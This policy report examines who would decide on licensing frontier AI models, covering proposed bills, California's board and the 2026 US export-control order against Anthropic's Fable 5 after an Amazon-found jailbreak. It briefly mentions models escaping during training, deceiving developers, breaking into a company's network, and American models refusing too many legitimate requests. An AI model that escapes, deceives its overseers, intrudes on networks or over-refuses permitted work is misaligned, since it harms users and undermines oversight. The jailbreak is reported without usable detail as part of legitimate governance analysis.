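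### Reputation and the power to write the criteria

The panel would score an applicant partly on its resources, abilities and "reputation". Mowshowitz took this to mean that a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. He wrote that an administration that disliked Elon Musk could deny him a permit, and that newcomers with no reputation might never get one. He also disliked the scoring because a developer would gather its expensive chips and collect as many points as it could without knowing what total would be enough.

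One reply is that a developer's past conduct is relevant to whether it will carry out its safety plan. A regulator that had to ignore a company's concealment of a failed test would make worse decisions. Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He thought companies would game any purely technical rules, and that rules strict enough to withstand a reckless lab would have to be much harsher on everyone else, but he didn't trust the government with the discretion to consider past conduct.

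Some of the disagreement would disappear if the statute replaced "reputation" with a list of recorded events, such as past violations, security breaches and wrong forecasts. A newcomer would then have a clean record rather than no reputation. The statute could also set minimum scores for the most important items, so that a generous insurance policy couldn't make up for weak precautions against the model escaping. Mowshowitz wanted more of the training criteria to be firm requirements of this kind.

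The panels would make favouritism harder, since a president who wanted to punish one company would need two out of three randomly chosen judges to agree. But the judges would apply criteria that the agency writes, and the administrator would have unusually broad power over them. New rules could take effect without the normal waiting period if the administrator found that delay would increase a major security risk. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. A court could weaken a rule that made the criteria stricter only with clear and convincing evidence that weakening it was safe or that the administrator had exceeded the law.

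Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had ever read, and expanded on this in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Mowshowitz thought this was mostly exaggerated, but agreed that the 20% provision should be removed. The provision would certainly undermine the panels, which are meant to protect individual cases from the administrator, because the administrator could change the passing score while a case is pending. It would help to apply new criteria only to later applications, with an exception for newly discovered dangers.

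### Who gets a second chance

Mowshowitz's strongest objection was to the appeals process. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because their priority is to avoid convicting an innocent person. He argued that a frontier AI regulator's priority should be to avoid licensing a dangerous model, yet this bill lets the company make its case to a panel, then an appeals board, then the courts. He would rather have given developers an easier test and only one attempt.

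The effect could be large. Suppose the appeals board has three members, each judge and each board member independently decides 20% of cases wrongly, and the losing side always appeals if it can.

| Who may appeal, and votes needed to overturn | Unsafe runs licensed | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Applicant only, two of three | 19.7% | 1.1% |
| Applicant only, all three | 11.1% | 5.1% |
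| Applicant or deputy, two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |

An ordinary appeal open only to applicants nearly doubles the share of unsafe runs that get a licence. In practice the increase would be smaller, because the appeals board would repeat some of the panel's mistakes.

The third row, where the board can overturn a refusal only unanimously, looks like the best compromise. Appeals then correct about half of the wrongful refusals and add few wrongful grants. Giving the deputy an equal right of appeal also restores the balance, but if both sides always appeal, the board decides every case again and the panel's work is wasted. A deputy who appealed only the most doubtful permits would be more useful.

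Another reply in the bill's defence is that a developer must win all four permits. If each panel wrongly refuses 10.4% of safe applications and there are no appeals, a safe model passes all four only 64.5% of the time. Robins thought the structure favoured refusal overall and liked it for that reason. One reader who replied to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a repost of Mowshowitz's article, called the rulemaking section a "one-way ratchet", because the agency would have to make formal findings before relaxing a rule but not before tightening one.

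This reply works better for release than for training, because refusing a later permit can't undo a theft or an escape during the training run. The training permit has to be sound on its own, so Mowshowitz's objection still applies to that permit, though changing the appeals board's voting rule would address most of it.

Another reader wanted technical experts to decide the appeals, advised by a lawyer who doesn't vote, with judges checking only that the process was fair. Britain's embryology regulator already uses legal advisers in much this way. Under this arrangement, courts would not have to judge whether a forecast of an AI model's abilities was convincing.

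### Private auditors in the 2025 version

The Center rewrote its bill a year later as the Responsible AI Act. According to its announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2025), the act would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Other developers would need independent auditors to confirm that a model had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy the model.

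The government therefore still decides. In a fundraising appeal, Green-Lowe described a small office that could block a model whenever an audit didn't satisfy it. A developer needs both a favourable audit and the office's agreement to release a model. Neither description mentions panels of judges, and the permits in both are for deployment, not training. A training run could still have to meet the bill's security standards for large data centres.

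Green-Lowe gave a political reason for the change, writing that the new version was more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. He didn't say anyone had found a fault in the random panels, so the revision is weak evidence about whether they would have worked.

He made a practical case for compulsory audits. Outside evaluators currently have little bargaining power, because a developer can do without them. Many companies rush them and give them an early version of a model that lacks some of the final version's abilities. If a company couldn't release its model without a satisfactory audit, the evaluators could insist on proper access.

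The weak point is how auditors are chosen. Suppose an auditor passes 20% of unsafe models, and the government office independently passes 20% of those that reach it. If every developer gets one auditor, 4% of unsafe models reach the public. If a developer can try three auditors without disclosing it and submit the most favourable report, 9.8% do. The drafters could have kept the random draw from their first bill and used it to assign auditors, which would also stop auditors from competing to be lenient. Requiring developers to hand over every audit they commission would be simpler but harder to enforce.

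The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) described its act as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity, but admitted that it was ambitious by the standards of Congress. The Center later lost its funding. Private audits remain a popular idea and appear in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Under that act, a single under secretary would license the auditors.

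### ControlAI's commission

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed an ordinary regulatory commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would take the government's AI Safety Institute out of the Department of Commerce, rename it the AI Security Institute and make it an independent agency with licensing powers. The president would nominate the commissioners and name one of them as chair. The Senate would confirm the commissioners, who would serve staggered terms.

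Under the proposal, no party could hold more than "half-plus-one" of the seats. This works as intended on a five-member commission, where one party could hold three seats. On a six-member commission, one party could hold four, a two-thirds majority, so the statute should specify an odd number of seats. The proposal doesn't protect commissioners from dismissal, and since the Slaughter ruling, Congress probably couldn't add that protection. The party limit would therefore need a voting rule that requires minority votes.

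Unlike the Center's later bill, this plan licenses training. A developer would need permission for any run above 10^25 operations, and its application would have to explain how it would manage the risks and shut the model down if they became unacceptable. Large data centres and companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need licences. The training threshold is about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, by the estimate cited earlier, so the commission would get far more applications than it would with a threshold of 10^26. It would have to leave most of them to its staff. ControlAI's plan allows automatic approval only when a new application is substantially similar to one that has already been granted a licence.

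The plan also bars the commissioners from licensing an AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, or one that improves other AI systems. Congress itself would thus settle the largest question of acceptable risk, much as the British Parliament did when it set a 14-day limit on embryo research. But someone would still have to predict whether a proposed training run would produce such a model, and the members of a commission could easily disagree about that.

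A separate AI Security Board, staffed by experts and working with a scientific advisory group, would set the thresholds for licensing and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Different people would therefore write the criteria and apply them, and the board could stop a run that the commission had licensed. ControlAI didn't explain who would appoint the board or what would happen if the two bodies disagreed. For emergency shutdowns, the board would also need to let one member act alone, as the NRC's chairman can.

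ControlAI suggested that the regulator fund itself through fees on the companies it regulates, as the FDA does, partly to ensure prompt action. Companies that pay for reviews tend to get deadlines in return. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the agency could depend on three or four companies for most of its budget, and it might lose money by refusing a licence. Fixed annual fees, owed whatever the agency decides, would reduce that risk.

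The group doesn't seem to insist on a commission. In a footnote, it accepted that Congress might prefer to leave the institute in Commerce, move it to another department or create a committee of several agencies.

### California's Board of Frontier Models

Of these proposals, California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closest to becoming law. The original bill would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to receive developers' safety certifications and issue guidance. That summer, legislators put a five-member Board of Frontier Models above the division. In August they dropped the division and expanded the board to nine members. The board would have been part of the Government Operations Agency.

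Under the final text, the governor would have appointed five of the nine members, with the consent of the state Senate. One had to come from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, which publishes models for anyone to use. The other three had to be experts, one each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members each.

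To limit conflicts of interest, the Center would have kept recent employees of frontier labs out of senior posts, whereas California reserved a seat for the industry and relied on the other eight members to outvote its holder if necessary. Splitting appointments between the governor and the legislature also gave the board some independence. However, if a simple majority was enough, the governor's five appointees could decide any vote. With a threshold of six, they would have needed at least one member chosen by the legislature. The Slaughter ruling concerns federal officials, so a state could still protect the members of such a board from dismissal.

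The board would not have issued training licences, and a developer that met SB 1047's pre-training requirements could have started a run without anyone's approval. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises what the bill required of developers. Before training, they had to adopt a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. CSIS noted that the bill also placed duties on the auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

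The board's job was to approve or reject regulations that the Government Operations Agency proposed, which would have updated the definition of the models covered by the law and set requirements for audits. This is still a considerable power, since moving the threshold for coverage could bring a dozen companies under the law or release them from it. It also suits a board quite well, because the regulations would have been proposed only about once a year, leaving time for nine people to meet, and because deciding which models are dangerous enough to regulate involves values as well as engineering.

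Critics objected to the board anyway. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* complained that "unelected bureaucrats" would set vague guidelines and predicted that open-source developers would be unable to follow them. The open-source member would have had only one of nine votes, which would have done little to reassure critics who expected the other eight members to disagree.

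Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he thought any framework needed to keep pace with the technology. In the passage the Assembly committee quotes, he didn't criticise the board. Annual regulations were the part of the bill best suited to keeping pace with the technology.

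Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. The July 2025 version of the bill no longer included the Board of Frontier Models. The attorney general, a single elected official, would have received reports of serious incidents and updated the definition of a large developer. The only multi-member body left was a 14-person consortium to plan a public computing cluster, which would have dissolved after delivering its report.

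SB 53 became law, and New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI, which favours stronger rules, notes that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate for the risks. That largely explains why these laws have no board. If a company only has to publish a safety plan, an official can check that the plan exists, and nobody has to judge whether it is adequate. A licensing bill published by the New York State Senate would require such judgements, and it provides for a secretary, an advisory council and formal hearings.

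The table compares the four proposals in this section. A dash means that the proposal, or the published summary of it, gives no rule.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who appoints them | Approval threshold | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Three judges drawn at random, for each of four permits | The administrator | – | 60 days, as a target | Standing appeals board, then the courts |
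| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | The Frontier AI Administration, after a private audit; deployment only | – | Both the auditor and the office must be satisfied | – | – |
| ControlAI | A commission; a separate board can order shutdowns | The president, with Senate consent, for the commission | – | – | – |
| California's SB 1047, final version | A nine-member board, on regulations only; no licences | The governor (five), the Speaker (two) and the Senate Rules Committee (two) | – | First regulations due by January 2027, then yearly | – |

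## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

Congress hasn't passed any of the federal licensing proposals, but in June 2026 the executive branch used an export-control letter to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both decisions concerned the release of finished models, and neither company had needed permission to train them. These decisions are the closest thing the United States has had to licensing decisions on frontier AI, but it is hard to tell who made them.

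### Voluntary access, on paper

The government was approving customers before it had a formal system for doing so. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. It kept Mythos from the public and gave it to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more, so they could fix their software before attackers got similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a later list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, but the episode damaged officials' trust in the company.

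President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had withdrawn an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release, and the signed order cut this to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

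Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult several other officials, and the decision depends on classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems. Developers of covered models may then give the government early access and choose their first "trusted partners" with its help. One official therefore classifies the models, but the order gives nobody the power to approve a release, because developers do not formally need approval.

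*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing for the development or release of models. That statement covers only one section of the order, and a later clause preserves any power a department already has by law, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

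The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the system might miss important models if big developers declined to take part. The order didn't mention any penalty for declining. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

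### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

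Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy brought it up during a White House call about something else. A source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

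On the morning of 12 June, Bessent met the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and much less dangerous than one that disabled all the safeguards, but didn't persuade them. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

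The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It didn't tell Anthropic to withdraw the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. To that extent, an order about access could also interfere with development.

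Lutnick signed the letter, but he may not have been the main decision-maker. Bessent had been leading the government's response to Mythos, Cairncross had joined him in pressing Anthropic, and the NSA had reportedly been pushing for export controls before Fable came out. It isn't publicly known which of them made the final decision, or whether the president approved the order.

Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. A routine application therefore gets more formal scrutiny than this letter got, although the letter took two models away from all their users.

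### Legal power and evidence

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and another to require a licence when military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, might get hold of an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

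A harder legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department issued opinions that remote access to software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

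The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak, because the export rules don't treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

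The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the evidence. David Sacks, who advises the administration, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had proof. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

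Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's findings.

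Anthropic chose the tests and had a lot to gain, so outsiders should be somewhat cautious about the result. But the government published no analysis to compare with it. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but the report of his testimony doesn't mention any particular test.

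The letter remained secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But he didn't explain why that risk made the restrictions necessary (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The public record therefore doesn't show whether the government's mistake was letting Fable launch or stopping it.

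### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, and two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes a letter in which he wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". He didn't mention Fable in the letter, and he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

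The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was available again the next day. In a post on X, Lutnick attributed the decision to the export-control bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). He did not explain how the risks had changed.

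Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, lend staff to its evaluators and provide computing power for its research. A licensing agency might reasonably attach conditions like these to a licence. But Anthropic negotiated them in private while its main product was off the market, and outsiders could not tell which ones the government had demanded and which Anthropic had offered.

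### The request to OpenAI

During those talks, two White House offices, Cairncross's and the one that handles science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

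OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations on 26 June (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration would approve customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused.

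CAISI did more testing and company staff met officials. On 7 July a source confirmed that OpenAI had the "green light" for a wide launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but didn't describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

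The table sets out what is known about each decision.

| Decision | Who made it | Legal power | Evidence | Published reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Lutnick signed; final say not public | Export-control law | Amazon's report, which the NSA saw; any government tests not public | None; the press obtained the letter | No route announced |
| Mythos 5 for selected organisations, 26 June | Lutnick signed | Export-control law | "Significant progress" in talks; details not public | None; the press obtained the letter | No route announced |
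| End of all controls, 30 June | Lutnick announced it | Export-control law | An evaluation by the export-control bureau, not public | A brief post on X | – |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, 26 June | Two White House offices asked; final say not public | None cited; a request | Not public | General security concerns, through the press | No formal order to appeal |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6, 9 July | Not public | None cited | CAISI tests; results not public | None | – |

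### The administration's case

Officials believed that anyone with a Fable account might be able to get help with a serious cyberattack, so they wanted to act within hours. They issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's call. A commission bound by the Sunshine Act's notice rules would have found it harder to act that quickly. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that it could make sure national security agencies had strengthened their defences.

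Secrecy had some justification too. A detailed public explanation could have shown attackers how to get past Fable's safeguards, or revealed which weaknesses the NSA knew about. Officials reportedly thought a staggered launch of GPT-5.6 would let intelligence agencies look for threats before hostile governments could use the model.

A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic, telling Axios that the company had been overconfident and had dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated problem. The source said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had promptly fixed the flaw or paused access. A Commerce Department spokesman later said the department had addressed its concerns in "just two weeks".

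This is a good argument for letting one official stop a release at once, but a much weaker one for keeping the criteria secret for weeks afterwards. The government could have published a general standard for dangerous jailbreaks without describing Amazon's, and it could have shown Anthropic the evidence in confidence.

### Objections from left and right

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that this order may have been legitimate. It objects to a president controlling releases in secret and without a statute. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, an administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In the other,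 a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody outside the government could easily detect either abuse under the present arrangements.

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes licensing altogether, but one of its writers, Londoño (2026), thinks the informal system may be worse than an "FDA for AI". He argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the FDA must at least follow an established process and decide on technical grounds. He complains that nobody knows what made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The FDA's record in 2025 and 2026 is less orderly than this comparison suggests, but the agency does send a company a letter listing the problems when it refuses a drug.

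Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes a broader criticism that applies even if the letter was legal and the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify it. He argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise, had to improvise with powers meant for other things, and gave the company no due process. He wants Congress to write a proper framework, and several bills would replace the present arrangements.

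On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for these decisions. They sent their letter to six people: Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross, the secretary of state and the president's science adviser (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked what legal power officials had used to demand changes under threat of export controls, and how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal.

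The senators worried that unpredictable decisions would drive customers to Chinese models. They reported that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Fable order, though many other things can move a share price. Their stronger example was from that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network and the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

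### From August to December

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for covered models in early August but didn't publish it. On 29 September President Trump and several AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 4 October the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

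Clayton's appointment gives companies a more obvious person to deal with than they had in June. But a president can't give a task force licensing powers that no statute provides. To force a model off the market again, the government would presumably need an order from a department with its own legal powers, such as Commerce.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Audits could give the government a second source of evidence, which it needed in June, but they don't determine who may stop a release if the auditor finds a problem.

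### One circle of officials, and no procedure

Most of the objections would also apply to a board that acted in the same way. Of the nine questions in the senators' letter, only one is about which agencies and officials decide. Most of the others concern standards, legal powers, outside experts, appeals and records. A committee at Britain's embryology regulator made a similar mistake when it suspended licences without warning. A statute could have required Lutnick to show Anthropic the evidence, allow it a day to reply, give written reasons and accept an appeal, without adding a second decision-maker.

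Other faults came from keeping the whole decision among people who worked for the president. The same people heard the complaint, judged the evidence, imposed the controls, negotiated the terms and lifted the controls. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The security concern may have been genuine, but nobody independent of the dispute could examine the classified evidence and confirm it publicly.

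A commissioner from the other party might have done that, at the risk of dismissal. A court that could examine the evidence in private would be a more secure check.

About half a dozen officials took part in the Fable decision, but they weren't a board. They had no formal votes and published no dissents, and a colleague who disagreed couldn't block the letter. With so many people involved, the government also lacked the clear accountability of a single head. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, had to write to Lutnick to ask who in the administration would decide whether Fable could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

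A board wouldn't have settled the technical dispute either, because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Either a single official or a board could use such a scale, but a government shouldn't leave the companies to write it alone.

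For emergencies, Congress could let one official stop a release immediately. The order would lapse after ten days unless a panel confirmed it. In Anthropic's case, a panel would have had to hear both sides by 22 June, eight days before the controls ended. The law would also have to cover requests to delay a release, like the one to OpenAI. Otherwise officials could use such requests to avoid the panel, the written reasons and the appeal, and a company that knew what had happened with Fable would probably agree to wait.

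## Bills in the US Congress that name a decider

Members of Congress have written several bills that would give the government clear legal power to stop a frontier AI model, and most name the official or agency that would use that power. None had become law by early December 2026. Most of the bills would control the release of a finished model or allow an emergency stop. The main exception is the Sanders–Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would require permits for training.

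### A forerunner in the Senate

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The president would have chosen its head, an under secretary with national security experience, subject to Senate confirmation.

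The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing one, a developer would run an evaluation that the under secretary had designed and submit the results. The under secretary could review the model, and could prohibit its release only if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. A model that tended to deceive its developer would have passed unless the under secretary could connect the deception to one of these five risks.

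The under secretary had 90 days to finish a review and five more to tell the developer the result. A developer who was refused could ask for a second review, also with a 90-day limit, and could appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had another 90 days. With both, the process could take 280 days, by which time a newer model might have replaced the one in dispute.

S. 5616 did not specify what happened if a review ran late. It banned the release only of models that the under secretary had already prohibited, so a developer whose review was unfinished on day 90 could apparently release its model. It could apparently have done so on day 10 too, unless the Commerce Secretary had used a separate power to set timetables.

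Eight agencies, including the NSA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The under secretary could also have hired up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules. That would have made it easier to pay engineers properly, but also to dismiss one who reported something unwelcome.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would assign the testing to the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would face fines of at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme's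 stated purpose is to give Congress test data for later decisions about regulation.

### The FRONTIER Act's under secretary

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with four colleagues. It would license private firms to check the biggest developers and let the Commerce Secretary stop a model in an emergency. It wouldn't license training runs or models.

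A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the ordinary part of the scheme, setting minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, receiving incident reports and licensing the private firms. The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the 10^26 threshold that defines a frontier model. This would allow the official to remove models that are no longer near the frontier, but not to add a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

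An obvious criticism of the bill is that it creates this office in one sentence, in the list of definitions. The sentence specifies only the title and that the Secretary appoints the holder, with no qualifications, term or Senate vote. S. 5616 had spent several pages on the same job, including a $50 million budget and the fields in which staff needed expertise. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes no section that sets up or funds an agency, though developers would pay fees to cover the cost of a public register.

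The lack of detail matters because the under secretary is supposed to be the government's main source of technical judgement. Without a Senate confirmation process, the Secretary could appoint an excellent engineer within a week. But the Secretary could also appoint a loyal aide who knows little about AI, and senators couldn't question the choice beforehand.

### Licences for private verifiers

A company must hire a licensed verifier if it and its affiliates together had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The company must give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier assesses whether the company's precautions are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally, and reports at least every six months.

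Each report goes to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so a company can't commission several audits and submit only the most favourable, as the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would have allowed. It can still choose the most lenient verifier. Some verifiers may have only one client, because only a handful of companies are big enough to need a verifier. Exclusive ties of this kind were associated with favourable votes at the FDA.

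The verifier's standard is unusual because it explicitly weighs benefits against risk. Precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $1 billion, so it would seem to pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. Reasonable people could find that too risky, or think that the benefits shouldn't count if they go mainly to the company's shareholders. The bill leaves this judgement to a private firm that the company has hired, at least until the under secretary writes more detailed rules.

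Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, supports the arrangement. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes this fast, and that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would work better. To hold verifiers accountable, the bill requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

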